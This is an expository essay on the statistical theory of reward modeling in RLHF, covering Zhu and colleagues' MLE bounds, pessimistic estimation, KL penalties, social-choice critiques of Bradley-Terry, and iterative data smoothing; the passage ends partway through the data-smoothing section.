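# Banghua Zhu's View of Preference Learning and RLHF

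## Reward modeling as statistical estimation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT this way. With this method, developers have to estimate from a limited number of comparisons how people would judge responses that nobody has compared.

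Banghua Zhu treats that estimate as a statistical problem. Zhu is co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI infrastructure company RadixArk, according to SGLang's summit program (2026), and an assistant professor at the University of Washington, according to UW ECE's *Banghua Zhu*. Zhu has not published this view as a single statement, so the account here combines results from joint papers, most of them with Zhu's doctoral advisers at Berkeley, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao.

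*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the earliest of Zhu's papers on RLHF, takes InstructGPT as the standard case. A developer starts with a language model trained on a large body of text. Existing models write K responses to each prompt in a stored collection, and a human labeler ranks them from best to worst. The developer uses these rankings to fit a reward model, a function that gives each pair of prompt and response a single number. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. In this last step the language model is the policy, the rule that picks a response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book-length introduction, adds a stage before the reward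 model called instruction tuning, which is ordinary supervised training on example answers.

Labelers give no further input after the ranking step. PPO trains the policy using only the reward model's scores, so any errors in how the reward model represents people's preferences carry over to the policy.

### From rewards to comparisons

Labelers supply rankings and the reward model has to supply numbers, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of response $a$ to prompt $s$. The probability that a labeler prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ is then

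$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a_1)}}{e^{r(s,a_0)}+e^{r(s,a_1)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_0))}}.$$

Under BTL, two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 0.73, a gap of 2 to 0.88, and a gap of 3 to 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward, however many are collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, proves this invariance and describes BTL as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

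BTL assumes both that better responses win more often and that the log-odds of winning add up along a chain. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Real comparisons might not fit this pattern.

For rankings of more than two responses, Zhu and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce (PL) model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks a favorite from all K responses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, then a favorite from those that remain, and so on. If $\sigma(0)$ is the top response, $\sigma(1)$ the next and so on down, the probability of the whole ranking is

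$$P(\sigma \mid s) = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(s,a_{\sigma(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K-1} e^{r(s,a_{\sigma(j)})}}.$$

If three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the one with reward 1 ranks first with probability $e/(e+2)$, or 0.58, second with probability 0.31 and last with probability 0.11. When K is 2, the formula reduces to BTL.

### The estimator and its error

Zhu and colleagues add some simplifying assumptions. They treat each prompt as a one-step decision, called a contextual bandit, in which the labeler judges the responses to the current prompt and nothing carries over to the next. A later part of the paper extends the results to decisions with several steps. They also assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(s,a) = \langle\theta, \phi(s,a)\rangle$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response. In practice $\phi$ would come from the pre-trained language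 model with its last layer removed. They hold $\phi$ fixed to keep the analysis simple and use the comparisons to estimate only the weights $\theta$, though they acknowledge that InstructGPT's training can also change $\phi$. The feature vectors have length at most $L$, and the true weights $\theta^\star$ have length at most $B$. The coordinates of $\theta$ must also sum to zero, which removes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward when each response has its own coordinate.

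The linearity assumption also means that some $\theta^\star$ in the model class reproduces the true reward exactly, a condition called realizability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) calls the Zhu paper foundational, highlights this assumption, and says theoretical work on preference learning commonly makes a similar one.

Fitting the reward model is now a familiar exercise. For the $i$-th comparison, let $x_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus the features of the other one. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the $\theta$ that makes the observed choices most probable:

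$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle\theta,\,x_i\rangle}}.$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences, and the quantity it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss that developers already use to train reward models. The paper's contribution is a guarantee. For any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

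Here $C$ is a constant, and letting $\lambda$ shrink like $1/n$ keeps the right side at order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. If the number of features doubles, it takes roughly twice as many comparisons to keep the same bound. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes few extra comparisons, because it adds only about 4 to $d+\log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is likely to be in the thousands.

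The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward gaps. It enters the bound because the size of a large gap is hard to estimate from comparisons. A response that wins 99.9% of the time and one that wins 99.99% of the time look nearly the same in a data set of ordinary size. The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents of $\gamma$, but the proof by Zhu and colleagues in the March 2023 version of the paper allows for gaps as large as $2LB$ and arrives at $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB})$. With that formula, raising $LB$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 1,800. Because the bound describes rates, it should not be used to forecast how much data a given reward model needs.

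The proof takes three steps. First, the loss curves upward around $\theta^\star$ by at least $\gamma$ in every direction that the comparisons cover, so an estimate far from $\theta^\star$ in such a direction would have a higher loss. Second, $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss, so its loss is at most that of $\theta^\star$, which bounds its distance from $\theta^\star$ in terms of the slope of the loss at $\theta^\star$. Third, that slope is an average of $n$ independent noise terms with mean zero, one per comparison, so its size is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

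The left side of the bound needs as much attention as the right. The paper does not measure the ordinary distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^\star$. Setting $\lambda$ aside, it measures

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_D} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle\hat\theta-\theta^\star,\,x_i\rangle^2},$$

which is the typical error in the estimated reward gap over the pairs that labelers actually compared. Suppose a prompt has four responses, each with its own coordinate, and labelers compare A with B and C with D but never cross between the pairs. Raising A and B by five points and lowering C and D by five leaves the probability of every observed comparison unchanged. The data cannot tell these two sets of rewards apart, and an error in that direction counts as zero. A true norm gives zero only to the zero vector, so this measure is a semi-norm. No better measure was available, because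 an ordinary distance would include errors that no amount of data of this kind could reduce. A single kind of comparison that links the two pairs, say A with C, would close the hole.

In a simulation with four possible responses, Zhu and colleagues varied the sample size $n$ from 10 to 500, with 100 trials at each size. The error measured in the semi-norm shrank as the theory predicts, but a policy that maximized the estimated reward continued to perform poorly because it could choose responses in directions the semi-norm does not measure.

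Real reward models are neural networks, for which the theory is weaker. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues let $r_\theta$ be nonlinear, with limits on its values, its gradient and its curvature in $\theta$. The bound then gains an extra term that is proportional to the curvature limit and does not shrink as $n$ grows. They write that a vanishing rate "remains open", though the error itself may still vanish. They also show that with unlimited data the true parameters minimize the expected loss, whether the reward is linear or not, as long as BTL holds. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, have since established a convergence rate for BTL reward models built as deep networks on embeddings, which covers part of the gap. Reward models that also retrain the underlying features, as InstructGPT's could, depart further from the 2023 assumptions.

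### Whether one number per response is enough

All of these guarantees assume that a true reward generated the comparisons. This assumption can fail even when each labeler is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A BTL fit to these comparisons gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is about 0.69 per comparison, against 0.64 for a model that predicts the true frequencies, so a developer watching the loss curve might well not notice the problem.

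One way to address this problem is to drop the reward. General-preference methods directly learn the probability that one response beats another, without requiring that the probabilities come from a score. The developer then looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. In the example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach as Nash learning from human feedback, and Ye and colleagues (2024) analyzed a version with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that the equilibrium corresponds to Fishburn's maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1984. The computation is harder than in RLHF because training has to solve a game instead of maximizing a score.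 How much a developer gains depends on how common cycles are in real comparison data, which the three-labeler example doesn't show.

When labelers disagree, BTL can rank responses differently from the majority even if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three labelers out of five rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative. If every pair is compared equally often, fitting BTL gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the data A beats B 60% of the time. More comparisons from the same people would make the developer more certain of these rewards without correcting the ranking.

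This is a known property of the method. With unrestricted rewards, the BTL fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. The result is defensible here, since nobody puts B last and two people put A last. But it depends on a way of weighing people against each other that is built into the formula and that nobody chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistical approach that Zhu's papers helped to start, lists heterogeneous feedback among the basic difficulties, alongside noise and subjectivity.

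Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that maximum likelihood makes sense when people are noisy observers of one common truth, but much less sense when they have "legitimate differences of opinion". For that case they turn to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and test reward learning against two of its axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every labeler ranks $a$ above $b$, the learned reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking the model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward produces that ranking.

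Their setting is close to Zhu's, with fixed features and a linear reward. They even assume that each labeler's own ranking comes from a linear reward. They prove that BTL fails both axioms, as does any rule that minimizes a loss from a broad family of convex functions, including hinge loss. Whether the majority failure is a flaw is arguable, for the reason just given. The Pareto failure is much harder to excuse, because the learned reward can reverse a preference that every labeler shares. Intuitively, one vector $\theta$ has to fit all pairs at once, and fitting the contested pairs can lead to a value that gets a unanimous pair wrong.

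The problem here comes from the linear restriction. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work found BTL to be Pareto optimal when rewards can take any value, so a flexible neural network may suffer less than the fixed-feature model that Zhu's theorems cover. Their theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. It also doesn't contradict Zhu's bound, which guarantees recovery of $\theta^\star$ when there is one. In Ge and colleagues' examples, each labeler has a different $\theta$, and there is no single $\theta$ for the group.

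Ge and colleagues construct a linear rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both axioms. They also prove that every linear rule based only on majorities violates Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that accepts partial rankings and cycles and produces fewer violations than linear BTL, but it leaves open how to run the method efficiently when there are many responses.

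The best defense of BTL is that a reward model can be useful even if the logistic curve gives the wrong probabilities. Sun and Shen argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same best response. They show that BTL has this property, which they call order consistency, and propose a substitute objective that also has it and works with off-the-shelf binary classifiers. They compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six base language models and two data sets.

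That defense works for the greedy policy in Zhu's 2023 theorems, which always takes the highest-scoring response. It covers less of RLHF as developers practice it, where a KL term penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from the starting model's. With a penalty of weight 1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by $e$ raised to their reward gap. Doubling every reward preserves the order, but for a gap of 2 it raises that multiplier from about 7 to about 55, so the size of the gaps matters too. The defense also assumes that a right order exists, which isn't true for the three labelers in the cycle.

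Zhu and colleagues do not claim that BTL is the correct account of human choice. In their conclusion, they list other models, including the Thurstone model and cardinal models, as open problems and call for a general characterization of how people behave when they give feedback. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a step in that direction with a probabilistic reward model that contains BTL as a special case under particular distributional assumptions. Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with one derived from normally distributed noise. With noise of variance 1 on each response, a gap of 1 gives a win probability of 0.76, compared with 0.73 under BTL. Thurstone's model still assigns one number to each response, so it cannot represent the cycle either.

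## Data coverage and pessimism

The error bound for the reward model guarantees little about responses that differ from the ones labelers compared. Policy training then searches all responses for the highest score, without limiting the search to those the data cover well. A response that labelers have rarely judged can therefore get the highest score by chance. Zhu and colleagues constructed a small example in which this happens no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

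### Four responses and one unlucky comparison

The example has one prompt, four responses and true weights $\theta^\star = (-1,\, 0.1,\, 0.9)$. Labelers compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons and $a_2$ with $a_3$ once. They never see $a_4$, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ (large $n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
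| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The first two responses differ only in the second feature, so the $n-1$ comparisons between them give an accurate second weight. The first weight depends on the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Under BTL, $a_2$ wins that comparison with probability $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})$, or 27%, even though it is the worse response. If $a_2$ wins, a larger first weight always fits the data better, and only the limit $B = 2$ on the length of $\theta$ stops the estimate from growing. The MLE of the first weight is then about 1.36, while the true value is −1. The greedy policy chooses $a_1$ and gets one point less reward than it would from $a_4$.

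With large $n$, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. The theorem guarantees only that it stays above 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1, because the proof rounds down. The semi-norm error is nevertheless small, because the mistake of 2.36 in the first weight contributes only $2.36/\sqrt{n}$ to it. That contribution is 0.11 at $n=500$ and keeps shrinking as $n$ grows.

This result depends on an unusual data set in which labelers compare $a_2$ with $a_3$ only once, whether $n$ is 50 or 5 million. If they drew pairs from a fixed distribution that included this pair, the number of such comparisons would grow with $n$, and the MLE would converge to the right weight. Eleven comparisons of the pair would cut the chance of a misleading majority from 27% to about 5%. So the theorem doesn't show that maximum likelihood fails in the ordinary large-sample sense. The problem is still a reasonable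 worry for language models, which can produce so many different responses that a larger data set may add new rare directions. How often this happens in real preference data is an empirical question.

The easiest fix is often to collect the missing comparisons. Zhu and colleagues point out that a developer can look for the pair with the largest value of $\|\phi(s,a_1)-\phi(s,a_2)\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}$, which measures how poorly past data cover the difference between two responses. In the example, this pair contains one of the first two responses and one of the last two. Pessimism is meant for developers who can't collect more data.

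### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The idea of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and rewards and cannot try anything new. If an action appears once in the log with a lucky result, an agent that ranks actions by average reward will rate it highly. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied agents that rank actions by a lower confidence bound on their reward. Such an agent needs the log to cover one good policy, whereas an agent that uses averages may need it to cover every policy it could choose.

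The 2023 paper carries this over to comparisons in four steps:

1. Fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood as before.
2. Form a confidence set of all weight vectors with $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le f$, where $f$ is the right side of the MLE error bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains $\theta^\star$.
3. Score each policy $\pi$ by the lowest average reward that any member of the set gives it. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the policy's average feature vector over prompts and $v$ for a fixed reference vector. The score is then

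$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle \hat\theta,\, \bar\phi_\pi - v\rangle \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|_2 .$$

4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The first term is the ordinary estimate and the second is the penalty. If $k$ of the $n$ comparisons inform some direction, the norm in that direction is about $\sqrt{n/k}$. Since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty scales as $1/\sqrt k$, so it depends on the number of relevant comparisons rather than the total. The method picks the worst $\theta$ once for the whole policy, which is less harsh than assuming the worst about every response separately, because there may be no single $\theta$ that is bad for all of them.

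With $v=0$ in the four-response example, no response can score above its true reward as long as the confidence set contains $\theta^\star$. So $a_1$ scores at most −0.9 and $a_2$ at most −1, while $a_3$ scores 0 because its features are zero. The pessimistic policy therefore takes $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1.

The simulation mentioned earlier used this example, and Zhu and colleagues report that the pessimistic policy's loss approached zero, while the greedy policy's did not. This confirms the theorem on the example constructed to prove it, but I don't expect it to predict the size of the benefit on real data. The theorem's constants are also very conservative. With $C=1$ and 95% confidence, the penalty on $a_4$ falls below 0.1 only after about 50 million comparisons, so the simulation presumably used a much smaller penalty.

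### The coverage coefficient

Define a policy's loss as the average true reward of the best policy $\pi^\star$ minus its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

$$2f\;\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}-v)\big\|_2 .$$

The last factor is the coverage coefficient, which is small when the comparisons are informative about the responses that the best policy would choose. The bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover bad policies, because the pessimistic estimate never exceeds the selected policy's true value. The only possible loss comes from underestimating $\pi^\star$, by at most twice the penalty on $\pi^\star$. A greedy policy's loss also includes any overestimate for the response it picks. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so the pessimistic policy does at least nearly as well as every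 policy that the data cover well.

Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the class of problems with a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$, taking $v=0$. If $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge 2$ and $n$ is at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem in this class. The hard problems have $d/3$ prompts, each with one response of doubtful value that receives only a $2/\Lambda^2$ share of the comparisons. Since $f$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the upper bound depends on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ in the same way, so no method can improve on pessimistic MLE in the worst case by more than a constant factor. If $\Lambda$ doubles, keeping the same worst-case bound requires four times as many comparisons.

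The reference vector $v$ is included because comparisons only reveal differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their first features are equal, so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With $v=0$, the coverage coefficient of the first response grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, even though the unknown weight doesn't affect which response is better. Setting $v$ to the second response's features prevents this. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

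That rule of thumb performs badly in their four-response example. Every comparison includes $a_2$, so the rule sets $v=\phi(a_2)$ and the method scores responses by how much they improve on $a_2$. Now $a_3$ and $a_4$ receive the large penalty, because only one comparison links them to $a_2$. If the confidence set is wide enough to contain the true parameter after an unlucky comparison, the policy always chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$. Its loss is then at least 1.0, while the greedy policy's loss averages 0.27. The theorem still holds, but the coverage coefficient of $a_4$ is now about $\sqrt n$, so the bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. Pessimism keeps a policy near a baseline unless the data support moving away, and $v$ sets that baseline. With $v=0$, the baseline happens to match $a_3$, which is nearly the best response.

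### The KL penalty as a form of pessimism

Pessimistic MLE is hard to run on a neural network, but InstructGPT's training already included a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues argue that this penalty keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, and that their analysis "supplies a theoretical rationale" for it. This is plausible because, if the compared responses come from the starting model, responses it rarely produces are also rare in the data, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from making them common.

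The KL penalty can stay small while the reward model's possible error becomes very large. Suppose a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 5%. This adds about 0.5 to the KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by the average of $\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ over the policy's own responses, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The same change raises this average by 2,500, and they show that the reward model's error on the policy's responses can grow with the square root of this average.

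Their illustration also has four responses. The starting model gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half of the time. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, have probability $1/(2n)$ each, and the remaining probability goes to a fourth response with reward 0. With probability of about 14%, none of the $n$ comparisons includes either rare response. The reward model then has no data to distinguish them and may give the high reward to the worthless one. If it does, and the KL weight $\beta$ is below $1/(2\ln n)$, the trained policy gives the worthless response more often than the safe one. With $n=1000$ and $\beta=0.05$, it gives the worthless response 96% of the time.

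Setting $\beta = 1/\ln n$, about 0.145 here, reduces the loss relative to the safe response to about 0.03, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to give a case in which no choice of $\beta$ works. So the KL penalty can provide enough pessimism in some problems, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

They propose a penalty based on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which equals their coverage measure up to a constant shift and scaling. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. With the added penalty, the limit is around 11, up to a constant. With a one-line change, they add the penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Like Zhu's guarantee, theirs depends on coverage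 of a single good policy. It doesn't require linear rewards, but the policy class must contain the best regularized policy. Getting the best rate also requires tuning $\beta$ to a coverage value that the developer doesn't know.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) stays closer to Zhu's original method. It trains the policy against an adversarial reward model, which is chosen to give the policy a low reward but is penalized for fitting the comparisons badly. This gradual penalty replaces the hard boundary of the confidence set. The objective also measures reward relative to a baseline policy, which serves the same purpose as $v$. In practice, the method adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO. Huang and colleagues object that its guarantee assumes a convex set of policies, which language models do not form, and prove that the method can fail without that assumption.

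### Whether greedy estimates are enough

A more direct challenge to pessimism comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood, make no correction for uncertainty, and compute the best policy under the KL penalty. "Greedy" here means trusting the estimate. The resulting policy is still random, unlike Zhu's greedy policy, which always takes the top-scoring response. Write $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the loss is at most $\epsilon$ once the number of comparisons reaches

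$$6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\; C_{\text{ref}}\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ measures how well the data cover the starting model and $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Cutting the loss by a factor of ten takes ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times under Zhu's bound.

The proof relies on the KL penalty, which ensures that every policy that could be optimal for some reward gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the starting model. Data that cover the starting model therefore cover all of these policies to some degree, and a response that looks good by chance cannot receive all the probability.

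This doesn't contradict Zhu's theorem, because Wu and colleagues define loss differently. Zhu counts only reward, while they also count the KL penalty, so by their definition a policy loses little if it misses a better response that is far from the starting model. For this argument to bring a policy within 0.1 of the plain reward of a response that the starting model gives 1% of the time, $\beta\ln 100$ must be below 0.1. Then $\eta$ is at least 46, where $e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{40}$. The coverage assumptions also differ. Wu and colleagues compare probabilities response by response, so $C_{\text{ref}}$ is infinite in Zhu's example if the starting model can produce $a_4$, which labelers never see. With Zhu's linear features, comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ give information about the value of $a_4$.

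The greedy guarantee weakens quickly as $\eta$ grows and the penalty weakens. Its factor of $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ is about 120 at $\eta=1$ and 80 billion at $\eta=10$. The guarantee is an upper bound, so the actual loss may be smaller. The experiments don't settle whether it is, since they use $\eta=1$, six responses and data collected during training. In them, greedy estimates performed similarly to optimistic ones, which add a bonus for uncertainty, but had slightly higher cumulative loss. The experiments don't test pessimism on a fixed data set.

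Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, give the clearest account of what pessimism adds. They study a simpler setting with $S$ prompts, $A$ responses and noisy rewards that the learner observes directly. Their method subtracts $\sqrt{4\log(2SA/\delta)/N(s,a)}$ from the average reward of a response seen $N(s,a)$ times, then applies the usual KL formula. Let $C^{\pi^\star}$ be the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is $\eta SAC^{\pi^\star}/n$ when the KL penalty is strong and $\sqrt{SAC^{\pi^\star}/n}$ when it is weak. They prove matching lower bounds in both cases.

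With rewards between 0 and 1, $C^{\pi^\star}$ is at most $e^\eta$. The pessimistic bound therefore depends on how far the optimal policy moves from the starting model, while the greedy bound allows for the furthest it could move. The difference is small at $\eta=1$, where $C^{\pi^\star}$ is at most about 2.7. At $\eta=10$ the limit is about 22,000, but a good policy that stays close to the starting model may have a coefficient of 5. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the same trade-off for methods without pessimism, which need either coverage of all policies or an amount of data exponential in $\eta$. It also uses pessimism to obtain a fast rate when the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy.

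A developer can roughly tell which case applies by dividing the spread of the reward scores by the KL weight. A spread of 4 and a weight of 0.1 give $\eta=40$, and at that value the greedy guarantee requires more comparisons than anyone could collect.

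## Overfitting, overoptimization and iterative data smoothing

Pessimistic MLE needs confidence intervals, which are difficult and computationally intensive to calculate for a neural network. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give this as a reason to look for a simpler method. Their method changes the preference labels while the reward model trains, and they designed it to fix two problems that OpenAI researchers had reported in 2022.

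### Two problems from practice

The first is reward overfitting. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that the reward model tended to overfit within one epoch, or one pass over the training data, when they shuffled all the comparison pairs together. They linked this to correlation between the pairs. A ranking of nine responses, for example, yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so the model was trained on the same responses repeatedly within the epoch. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into one batch prevented the overfitting and improved the loss on held-out comparisons.

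The second is reward overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

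Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The first formula peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the KL divergence of the peak wipes out the whole gain. For reinforcement learning it takes about seven times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held at $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more comparisons gave higher gold scores.

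### Rare comparisons as the cause

Zhu and colleagues attribute both problems to how cross-entropy loss handles long-tailed data, in which a few pairs make up most of the comparisons and many others appear only once or twice. Their example has one prompt and three responses, or "arms", with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once.

As in the four-response example from the 2023 paper, the worse response, arm 3, has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. But here the weights are unbounded, so if arm 3 wins, its fitted reward goes to infinity. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then chooses arm 3 and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

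They prove that for any $n$ above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the MLE's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 comes from multiplying the 37% chance that the rare pair appears exactly once by the 27% chance that the wrong arm wins.

The arbitrarily large loss occurs at the exact minimizer, which gradient descent approaches very slowly. The rare pair also makes up only a thousandth of the data in the example. If arm 3's reward were ten points above arm 1's, the average loss on new comparisons would rise by only about 0.007, which a developer would hardly notice. The mechanism can explain the overfitting in real loss curves only if rare pairs together make up a large share of the data, which is plausible for language models.

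### Why one gradient step helps

If all rewards start out equal, after one gradient step each arm's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. With the expected counts, arm 1 has 731 wins and 269 losses against arm 2. The difference is about +462 for arm 1, about −462 for arm 2, and +1 or −1 for arm 3. Arm 1 therefore has the highest reward whether arm 3 won or lost its single comparison.

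This protection lasts well beyond the first step. By a rough calculation, arm 3 takes about 80 times as many steps to overtake arm 1 as the estimated gap between arms 1 and 2 takes to come within 5% of its true value. Stopping training anywhere between those two points leads to the right choice of arm, which fits the common practice of training reward models for only an epoch or two.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a penalty on rarely seen arms, similar to pessimism. But arm 3 now ranks far above arm 2, which is equally good. A lower confidence bound would put arm 3 last because its reward is the least certain. One-step training instead leaves rare arms near their starting value, in the middle of the ranking. This placement does little harm if the policy only takes the top response and some well-covered response has won clearly. It matters more under a KL penalty, where the policy samples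 from the whole ranking.

The one-step reward also depends on how often labelers saw a response. A response that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons gets +100, while one that wins 90 of 100 gets +80. Zhu and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could keep training without overfitting to rare comparisons.

### Smoothing the labels

Iterative data smoothing (IDS) alternates between updating the model and updating the labels. Let $y_i$ be the label of comparison $i$, which starts at 1 if the labeler preferred $a_i$ to $a_i'$ and at 0 otherwise. In each epoch,

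$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; y_t), \qquad y_{i,t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_{i,t} + \frac{\beta}{1+e^{-(r_{\theta_{t+1}}(a_i)-r_{\theta_{t+1}}(a_i'))}} .$$

$L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the step size for labels, unrelated to the KL weight. Suppose $\beta=0.7$ and a comparison has the label 1. If the model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning, the new label is 0.72. If the model gives it only 30%, because most of the data favors the other response, the label drops to 0.51 and the comparison becomes almost neutral.

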